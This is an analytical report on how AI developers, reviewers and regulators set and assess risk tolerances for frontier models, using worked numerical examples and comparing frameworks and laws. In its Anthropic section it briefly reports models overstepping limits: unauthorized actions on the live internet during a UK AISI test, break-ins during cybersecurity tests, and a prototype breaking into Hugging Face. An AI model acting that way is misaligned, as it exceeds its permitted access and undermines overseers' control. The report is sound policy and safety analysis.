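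Assessors then have to connect the risk to what a model can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses expert judgment for this, as the nuclear industry does, though it describes a formula that turned test scores directly into risk as the ideal. For each step of a scenario, experts estimate a value at each of several capability levels. These estimates form a lookup table in which a developer can find the probabilities that correspond to its model's test results.

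*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applies the idea to a single step, in which a cybercrime group develops and deploys working malware. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. The experts estimated the group's chance of success with access to that model, and repeated the exercise for increasingly hard tasks. They had to extrapolate a long way, since solving a hacking problem is very different from running a criminal operation. A complete risk estimate would need a similar exercise for every step that AI affects.

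Both papers use a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate judgments, compare their reasons and then revise. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, each expert gives a best guess and a range, answering questions in a set order meant to reduce overconfidence. The cyberattack study also used language models with assigned personas as estimators and compared their answers with the experts'. Models can give far more estimates than a panel of experts has time for, but models trained on much the same text will probably share many of the same errors.

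Finally, the assessors combine the steps. The cyberattack study does this with a Bayesian network for each scenario, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on the ones leading into it. A computer draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

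### One limit, three thresholds

This example, again with invented numbers, shows how the estimate turns into a capability threshold. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to attack hospitals with ransomware. Without AI, 20% of attempts produce working malware. A tenth of those get into a hospital's systems, and each success does $5 million of damage. The total damage is 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $5 million = $10 million a year.

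Experts then estimate the chance that criminals would produce working malware with models of increasing ability. With the most capable model, the chance rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so the model adds 100 × 0.3 × 0.1 × $5 million = $15 million a year.

All four inputs are uncertain. In this example, the 90% range is half to double the best guess for the number of attempts and the rise due to the model, and 0.4 to 2.5 times the best guess for the break-in rate and the damage. The four errors are assumed to be independent, and each quantity is given a lognormal distribution, in which doubling is as likely as halving. The table shows the results, assuming the same proportional uncertainty at each level.

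| Hardest task the model solves | Chance of working malware | Added harm a year, best guess | Added harm a year, average | Added harm a year, with a 5% chance of being higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.25 | $2.5 million | $4 million | $13 million |
| Medium | 0.35 | $7.5 million | $12 million | $38 million |
| Hard | 0.50 | $15 million | $24 million | $76 million |

The average is higher than the best guess because harm can exceed the best guess by far more than it can fall short of it. Suppose the company will accept at most $10 million of added harm a year. If it uses the best guess, it needs stronger safeguards once a model solves hard tasks. If it uses the average, it needs them once a model solves medium tasks. If it wants to be 95% sure of staying within the limit, it needs them once a model solves easy tasks. A tolerance statement therefore has to specify how to treat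 uncertainty, or two people who agree on every estimate could still reach opposite conclusions about whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

In this example, even a capability test that perfectly measured the model's help to criminals would leave the company's estimate of the harm very uncertain. The rise due to the model accounts for less than a fifth of the uncertainty in the total (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale). The break-in rate and the damage account for almost two-thirds, and both depend largely on hospitals' defences.

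Assuming that the errors are independent may make the result look more certain than it is. For the hard level, the method gives a 90% range of about $3 million to $76 million. If the experts share a blind spot and all four errors go in the same direction, the harm could be as low as $0.6 million or as high as $375 million, even with every input inside its range.

### Anthropic's ratings in words

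Anthropic's approach is less formal. Its Risk Reports, which began in February 2026 and are due every three to six months, cover all the company's models, including those it uses only internally. For each of the four threats in its policy, Anthropic describes how the harm could occur, what its models can do, how they behave, and what safeguards it has, then gives an overall rating. The table summarizes the February findings, which mostly concern Claude Opus 4.6.

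| Threat | Main reasons given | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No dangerous coherent goals found, limited ability to deceive, monitoring and security | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Far from fully automating the work | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | High levels of relevant knowledge, but filters, user vetting and security against theft | Very low but not negligible |
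| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Not yet able to help well-resourced attackers make them | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The rating for known weapons depends heavily on safeguards, so it is an estimate of residual risk in the sense of Measure 2.6. The ratings for automated research and novel weapons rest mostly on what the model couldn't do, so a mistake about its capabilities would undermine them directly. Novel weapons got the worst rating of the four, even though Anthropic thought the model lacked the necessary ability. Anthropic called this threat "inherently uncertain" and said its potential damage was far greater than that of COVID-19.

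For each risk, Anthropic considers both the marginal risk, with other developers' systems as the baseline, and what it calls the "absolute" risk, the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. Considering absolute risk removes one of the excuses in the argument from competitors, because a company can't make its practices look safer by comparing them with a careless rival's if the assessment assumes that every developer follows the same practices.

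The rating for misalignment then changed several times. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", based on separate estimates of how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the summary called alignment risk "low" while the body called it "very low". A reader who noticed the correction could not have told how much the two ratings differed in risk.

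In August the rating rose to "low". In its September system card, Anthropic attributed this to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Three of these incidents were the break-ins that Anthropic's review of past tests had uncovered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fourth, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test without cyber safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there. Anthropic's rating for known weapons had also risen to "low", because of the gap in its filters.

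Raising a rating because of uncertainty makes sense even if the central estimate stays the same. Suppose a company has an argument that the risk is 1 in 100,000 and is 90% sure the argument is sound. If the argument is wrong, the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Mowshowitz would have chosen "low" for this reason even if he had accepted all of Anthropic's claims. He also points out that one of the eight claims in the August case is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", so the total could hardly have been "very low".

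The August case is structured as a calculation. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers the chance that it exists, the harm it would be expected to cause and the share of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts that this breakdown is true by definition but doubts it is useful, because he doesn't know how anyone would measure the quantities. Anthropic also states much of the calculation in words rather than numbers.

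For example, Anthropic says it is "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe and pervasive misalignment, and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These phrases fit quite different levels of risk. If "very unlikely" means 1% and safeguards prevent 60% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.4% of the full harm. If it means 5% and safeguards prevent half, the expected harm is 2.5%, about six times as much.

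### Whether a rating is a tolerance

A rating of "low" is an estimate of risk, the R in Measure 2.6, while a tolerance, T, is the level of risk that R must not exceed. The February summary gives four values of R, but it doesn't define "low" or "very low" in numbers, and it doesn't mention a rating at which Anthropic would stop developing or deploying its models.

The report instead compares the risks with benefits. Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks are low and the work keeps the company in a position to do various beneficial things. The report spends about four pages on those benefits, which include informing the world about AI and making risk-reducing practices practical. The section headed "Overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination" is less than a page long.

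A cost-benefit test can decide individual cases, but it doesn't set a fixed limit, because the acceptable risk rises with the expected benefit. A company that expects AI to cure most diseases could justify an enormous risk this way. The benefits Anthropic lists come mainly from staying at the frontier, so it could cite them in favour of almost any model. The company that judges the benefits also profits from going ahead.

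In the April update, Anthropic said it would have to speed up its safeguards work "in order to keep risks low", which suggests it would consider anything above "low" a failure. If the company wrote that down as a rule and defined "low", it would have much of a tolerance statement. The August increase had no obvious effect on its work as a whole. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, although it had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic accepted the risk by continuing, but that doesn't show it had set a limit.

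### What METR found behind "very low"

A verbal rating also needs supporting evidence. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but objected to how Anthropic had reached that rating in February.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey results would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

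Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had only seen summaries of the conversations. Following up only with the people whose answers implied more risk could still bias the results toward lower risk.

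The survey's wording may have done so too. Employees read in the title and opening line that the survey would help decide whether the model reached a higher safety level, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that the respondents were well calibrated, because its own randomized trials had shown that people find it hard to judge AI's effect on their work.

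METR's other objections would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic argued that if the model couldn't fully automate research, the risk was low. METR objected that progress could speed up enormously without full automation, because AI systems could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

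METR agreed with the rating largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it had done so in any dangerous field. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The evidence from public use came after the release, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

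METR had much more access for its review of the August report, including to a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high. No one could therefore have determined how much risk the models posed just from knowing whether they had crossed it.

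The independence of an outside review depends on its terms. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review, though it removed nothing. It had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's internal report. The November review mentions only a right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used it. This is an improvement on a veto, because readers of published reviews can't tell how many unfavourable ones a company has blocked.

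### False precision, missing data and disagreement

One objection to numerical estimates is that they look more exact than they are. A board that reads "$15 million a year" may forget that every input was a guess, and someone copying the figure into a summary can easily leave out the range. This is a good reason to publish the range and explain how the limit applies to it, but a weaker reason to prefer words. "Very low" can also give false confidence, as METR's review showed, and it is harder to prove wrong because nobody knows what would contradict it.

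The lack of historical data is a more serious problem. If a certain kind of catastrophe hasn't happened in ten years, assessors can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 0.3 a year, and even that assumes constant conditions. Showing the same way that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 a year would take about 300,000 years without such a catastrophe. Breaking a scenario into steps helps where the steps are common. Ransomware attacks happen all the time, so assessors can check some of their assumptions about them. There is no such record for a human-caused pandemic with a novel pathogen, and there may be none for several of the steps leading to one. Numerical limits are therefore more practical at present for cybercrime than for the catastrophes that developers worry about most.

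Experts may also disagree by orders of magnitude. Suppose five experts put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10 and five put it at 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 20. The geometric average, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 100. The choice of averaging method changes the answer fivefold, and no expert believes either figure. An honest assessor would report the two groups separately and find out why they disagree.

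Defenders of numerical limits can reply that a capability threshold requires the same judgments but leaves them unstated. If experts disagree a hundredfold about how many people will attempt an attack, they also disagree a hundredfold about how much risk a given threshold allows. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. The company could do the same with a limit on expected deaths, so stating the limit as a number would not remove the temptation to move it.

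The reply is mostly right, but capability thresholds have one advantage, which is that people who disagree about the numbers can still agree on what to do. An expert who expects one attempted attack a year and another who expects a hundred may both want filters on a model that can help make a weapon, and the company can start building the filters without settling who is right.

The experts disagree once the company has to decide whether the filters are good enough. Suppose, in the simple model of biological attacks, that the tolerance is 0.001 extra catastrophes a year and an AI model raises an attempt's chance of success by 0.004. The first expert would accept a filter that stops three attempts in four, while the second would want one that stops 399 in 400. With a filter that stops nine in ten, the first would release the model and the second would not, although they agree about the model's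 capabilities, the threshold and the tolerance.

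## How the frameworks compare with what the AI RMF, laws and assessors ask for

Developers can say they follow the AI RMF without proving it, because NIST does not certify anyone. Outside assessors and lawmakers now examine safety frameworks, and they have different expectations about acceptable risk. A framework that relies on capability thresholds meets only some of these expectations.

### Four items of the AI RMF

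In the table, a typical framework is one like Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. It has capability thresholds, safeguards tied to them and an internal review before release, but it gives no likelihood of harm.

| AI RMF item | Does a typical framework satisfy it? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern 1.3 | Partly | It sets how much effort each model needs, but by capability and not by tolerance |
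| Map 1.5 | Not at all | It describes harms and capabilities but no acceptable level of risk |
| Measure 2.6 | Partly | The developer assesses residual risk but has no tolerance to compare it with |
| Manage 1.1 | Fully | Someone with authority decides whether to release the model |

For Govern 1.3, it often won't matter whether a developer sets the level of risk management by capability or by risk tolerance, because a more capable model usually needs more risk management. It matters when the less capable model poses more risk. For example, a model with 100 million users that falls just below a capability threshold could pose more risk than a model just above it with 50 vetted testers, but the framework would direct more effort to the second.

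The verdict on Map 1.5 is the most open to dispute. NIST defines risk tolerance as a readiness to bear risk, and a company that promises to release any model below a certain threshold has documented some readiness, so the framework arguably satisfies Map 1.5 at least partly. But Measure 2.6 requires comparing residual risk with the tolerance, and nobody can compare residual risk with a list of abilities. If "tolerance" means the same thing in both items, the framework doesn't contain a risk tolerance.

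A developer might still satisfy Map 1.5 in private. NIST asks organizations to document their risk tolerances but doesn't ask them to publish the result, so an internal memo with a number in it would be enough. The verdict in the table therefore covers only the published framework.

The rating for Measure 2.6 is "partly" because developers do much of what it covers. Google DeepMind writes residual risk assessments and safety cases, and Anthropic publishes ratings. NIST also expects safety metrics to reflect real-time monitoring and response times when a system fails. OpenAI's newer rules on checking alerts and stopping models quickly fit that expectation well. Those rules apply to research systems whatever their capability rating, so OpenAI meets this part of the measure mostly without relying on its thresholds.

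Manage 1.1 is easy to satisfy as written. It calls for a determination of whether "development or deployment should proceed", and because of the "or", a decision about deployment alone seems to be enough. If Manage 1.1 is read as also calling for a risk tolerance, the frameworks only partly satisfy it, because the people who decide have no fixed standard to apply.

Another item, Map 5.1, fills this gap by having organizations identify the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback and other data. A developer that did this for its worst threat scenarios would have most of what it needs to estimate residual risk, and would find it easier to say how much risk is too much.

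The fit is poor partly because the standards are old. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk management standards were written for narrow systems, before frontier models existed. A hospital that buys a triage tool knows roughly who will use it and on whom, but NIST concedes that developers often can't tell what others will do with their systems. That helps explain why developers turned to capability, which they can test before anyone uses the model, but it doesn't make capability a measure of risk.

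### Berkeley's advice on Map 1.5

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AI RMF for developers of large general-purpose models. It was written mostly by researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and has no official standing. Its minimum steps for all users include setting risk-tolerance thresholds, and it recommends that developers recheck those thresholds at each major decision to go ahead.

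Under Map 1.5, they advise developers to rule out risks with a "substantial probability of inadequately mitigated significant, severe, or catastrophic outcomes". This wording covers likelihood, safeguards and severity, so it describes a limit on residual risk and doesn't mention capability. But it doesn't define "substantial", so a developer could set the limit at a yearly chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 and claim to have followed the advice either way.

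The thresholds can be numerical, verbal or both. Barrett and colleagues say they should reflect widely recognized ideas of unacceptable risk to users, communities and society, not only the organization's own tolerance. This advice goes further than NIST's. It doesn't settle who decides which risks are unacceptable to society, but a company that followed it would at least have to consider more than its own interests.

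Their example of a threshold is more useful than the general wording. A developer would refuse to develop or deploy an AI agent that met three conditions at once:

- It has abilities, such as advanced deception, that are sufficient to cause physical or psychological harm.
- There is a substantial chance that it won't correctly follow human intentions.
- Nobody can currently prevent or detect that failure adequately.

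A capability threshold covers only the first of these conditions. The second depends on the model's tendencies and the third on its safeguards, and both can change while the model's abilities stay the same. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 might have met all three conditions, although it was not rated Critical.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest leaving a margin of safety between the worst plausible failures and the unacceptable level, particularly for frontier models that may have unknown abilities. Suppose a developer's limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some catastrophe. If its best estimate is 1 in 15,000 but the worst plausible figure is 1 in 5,000, the model is within the limit on the best estimate but has no margin, because the worst plausible figure is over the limit. Requiring a margin is sensible where the estimate is mostly guesswork.

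NIST's Playbook describes a maximum risk tolerance, above which an organization won't deploy a system or will have to decommission it early. Early decommissioning matters because risk can rise after release, for example when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. A developer that checks a threshold only before release will miss this rise.

The Berkeley centre also published a 67-page profile for AI agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) says this profile advises developers under Map 1.5 to define several tiers of risk below their "red lines", with clear, measurable categories based on what a system can do.

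The newer advice to use capability tiers is closer to what developers already do, and tiers would give them earlier warning than a single threshold. But it is easier to follow partly because capability tiers don't include a probability, and estimating one was the hardest part of the older advice. The two approaches work best together, with capability tiers for the lower levels and a limit on residual risk for the red line.

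### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

NIST has come closer to the subject in a separate document, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025). The institute, NIST's group for advanced AI, has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The document is voluntary guidance and covers deliberate misuse, such as getting help with weapons or cyberattacks, but not accidents.

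As far as the public record shows, AI 800-1 was still a draft in early December 2026. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second public draft on 15 January 2025, and NIST took comments until 15 March. The draft cited President Biden's executive order on AI as part of its basis, and President Trump revoked that order five days after the draft's release.

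The draft says that misuse risk depends on how people build a model into applications as well as on the model's capability, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything a model can do. It also warns that a model may look dangerous on a simple benchmark but not in more realistic tests.

Its procedure starts with threat profiles. For each one, the developer identifies who might misuse the model, which chain of tasks leads to the harm, and where in the chain the model would help. The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The draft lists most of the quantities in the simple model of biological attacks, including the number of malicious actors, their willingness to act and the barriers they face. The developer estimates marginal risk, using existing models and other digital tools as the baseline.

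After that, the developer maps the capabilities it expects to the safeguards they would require. This mapping closely resembles a set of capability thresholds, but the risk assessment comes first and helps determine it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended much the same order in 2024.

The draft recommends that developers compare their past risk assessments with what happened after similar models came out. None of the developers' frameworks described earlier has a close parallel. If a company had predicted 50 serious misuse cases a year from its last model and found 5, or 500, it would have reason to adjust its next estimate. Undetected misuse would distort the comparison, and the method can't help much with catastrophes that have never happened, but it seems well worth doing for fraud and ordinary cybercrime.

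The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft of AI 800-1 doesn't specify how much misuse risk is acceptable. The Institute tells developers to consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances, which may reflect legal and regulatory obligations". The AI RMF doesn't set a tolerance either, so a developer needs its own to apply the draft.

The draft also allows tolerance to rise, and gives "increases in expected benefits" as a reason. This is economically defensible, since people accept more risk from a drug that cures cancer than from one that treats a minor ailment. But a frontier developer expects large benefits from nearly every new model. If its tolerance rises with each one, it will never act as a limit.

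The firmest language is about model theft. A developer that relies on keeping a model confidential to manage misuse should develop the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of unauthorized access. If that risk increases, the developer should adjust or halt development until the risk is "adequately managed". "Sufficiently" and "adequately" don't specify how much risk is acceptable, and NIST's older clause on stopping has the same gap.

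At least one commenter, the Center for AI Policy, noticed the gap. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), it welcomed the draft overall but put risk thresholds first among five changes it wanted in the final document.

### How SaferAI scored twelve companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues that draws on nuclear power, aviation and finance. They give equal weight to how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the whole process.

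A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best competitor's practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes risk tolerance. Most companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying each other, but they would find little to copy on tolerance.

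Nine of the twelve scored below 10% for setting a risk tolerance. The exceptions were Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%). OpenAI's result shows how the scoring works:

| Part of the criterion | OpenAI's score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describes an unacceptable outcome | At least 50% | It defines severe harm |
| Combines severity with probability | 10% | The definition has figures for severity but no probability |
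| Explains how it set the tolerance | At or near 0% | Almost no company sought outside guidance or justified departures from industry norms |

xAI also got 50% for its description, which referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and ended up with 13% for tolerance as a whole. So even a perfect description of the outcome would probably earn only about a quarter of the marks. This weighting seems right, because a company that names the disaster it wants to avoid, but not how much chance of it to accept, has done the easier part.

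A measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, might supply the limit that the thresholds lack, but no company scored above 10% for setting one. That score seems harsh for xAI, whose framework allowed a model to answer at most 1 in 20 restricted weapons queries. The researchers may have counted this cap as a measure of risk instead. None of the twelve companies scored above 50% for showing that its safeguards keep residual risk below its tolerance, which is unsurprising because the frameworks mostly lack a tolerance.

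Ten of the companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the model, such as attackers getting more skilled or needing fewer resources to draw out a model's abilities. A company that watches only its model's test results would miss such changes.

### What the scores leave out

A low score is evidence about a company's framework document, and the company may do much more or much less than it has written down. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities and say that outsiders can't tell which is true without independent audits.

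The scores also reflect whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could score well on capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch any danger in time. Scoring takes judgment, so a one-point gap in the SaferAI table probably means nothing. The table puts Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while another project, AI Lab Watch, used a broader set of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

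SaferAI also has a stake in the results. It discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Siméon Campos, whose proposal supplied the criteria, co-wrote the study. Neither fact makes the scores wrong, and the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for bias.

A bigger problem is that the 34% is for Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers mention the change in their revised text without scoring the new policy. The old policy's 50% for halting, the joint highest score, was largely for a promise to pause that Anthropic has since dropped. Its regular risk reports might raise its scores on other criteria, but nobody seems to have published a full rescoring of the 2026 frameworks.

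### Three legal texts

California, New York and the European Union have all adopted rules on frontier AI, but none of these rules states how likely a catastrophe may be before a developer must stop.

| Text | Does it set a level of acceptable risk? | What it requires on thresholds | Must a developer hold back a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | No, it defines severity only | Publish how the company defines capability thresholds | No general ban | Took effect 1 January 2026 |
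| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | Similar to California | No general ban | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | No, but the developer must set acceptance criteria | Measurable tiers defined by capability | Yes, if it finds the risk unacceptable | EU obligations began in August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

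California's figures are far lower than OpenAI's. The earlier example of an attack with 300 deaths and $20 billion in damage falls short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it would easily meet California's if the damage was to property. The statute still doesn't specify a likelihood. It uses the word "material", which is as vague about probability as "acceptable" is in company policies. A lawyer could argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack is material, and perhaps that a 1 in 100,000 chance is too.

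Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. In effect, the statute requires capability thresholds but lets each company set their level.

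California's law also requires the framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, and the AI RMF is an obvious candidate. NIST, in turn, says that law can influence an organization's risk tolerance and that organizations should follow existing regulations on it. A company can therefore follow both references and still have to choose its own tolerance.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. This improves on a purely voluntary policy, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A company that promises a filter that stops 39 attempts in 40 could be fined if its filter stops only 38, while a promise to "sufficiently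 minimize" the risk leaves room for a long dispute over whether the company kept it. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law in February 2026, the dispute depended on which of two readings of a single phrase was correct.

Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the SaferAI researchers scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because they found it more comprehensive. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework plays a similar role alongside its Preparedness Framework. If the compliance document is the less comprehensive one, the most specific commitments may be ones that no regulator can enforce.

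New York came closest to setting a level of acceptable risk. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Courts have long experience with "unreasonable", though it is no more precise than "material". They often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. A $10 million safeguard that removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 billion in damage would prevent $100 million in expected harm, so leaving it out would look unreasonable.

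A series of such rulings could have built a public standard of acceptable risk. This would have been slow, and the standard might have come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and aligned most of the text with California's law.

The EU's approach is closest to Measure 2.6. The AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. The introductory statement to its safety and security chapter, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls it "the best framework of its kind in the world". The Code is voluntary and Meta declined to sign it, but the Act's obligations still apply to Meta.

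A company that signs must define risk tiers for each of the main systemic risks, which are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company can also include estimates of risk or of the model's tendencies. The requirements so far amount to a capability-threshold framework.

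The Code also requires the company to explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, justify that method, and build in a safety margin. The company may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. A company that submits a list of thresholds and safeguards without an argument about acceptability hasn't met the Code's requirements.

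The company must also decide whether the model's combined systemic risk is acceptable. Capability tiers are little help with this, because nobody can add a High rating in biology to a Critical rating in cybersecurity. The company would have to estimate the risks in a common unit or make an overall judgment in words. Under a strict reading of the Code, developers therefore have more reason to produce risk estimates, which the Code leaves optional.

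How strictly the requirement is read depends on the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. If the AI Office rejected a company's justification and published its reasons, developers would have their first official indication of how much risk from a frontier model is too much.
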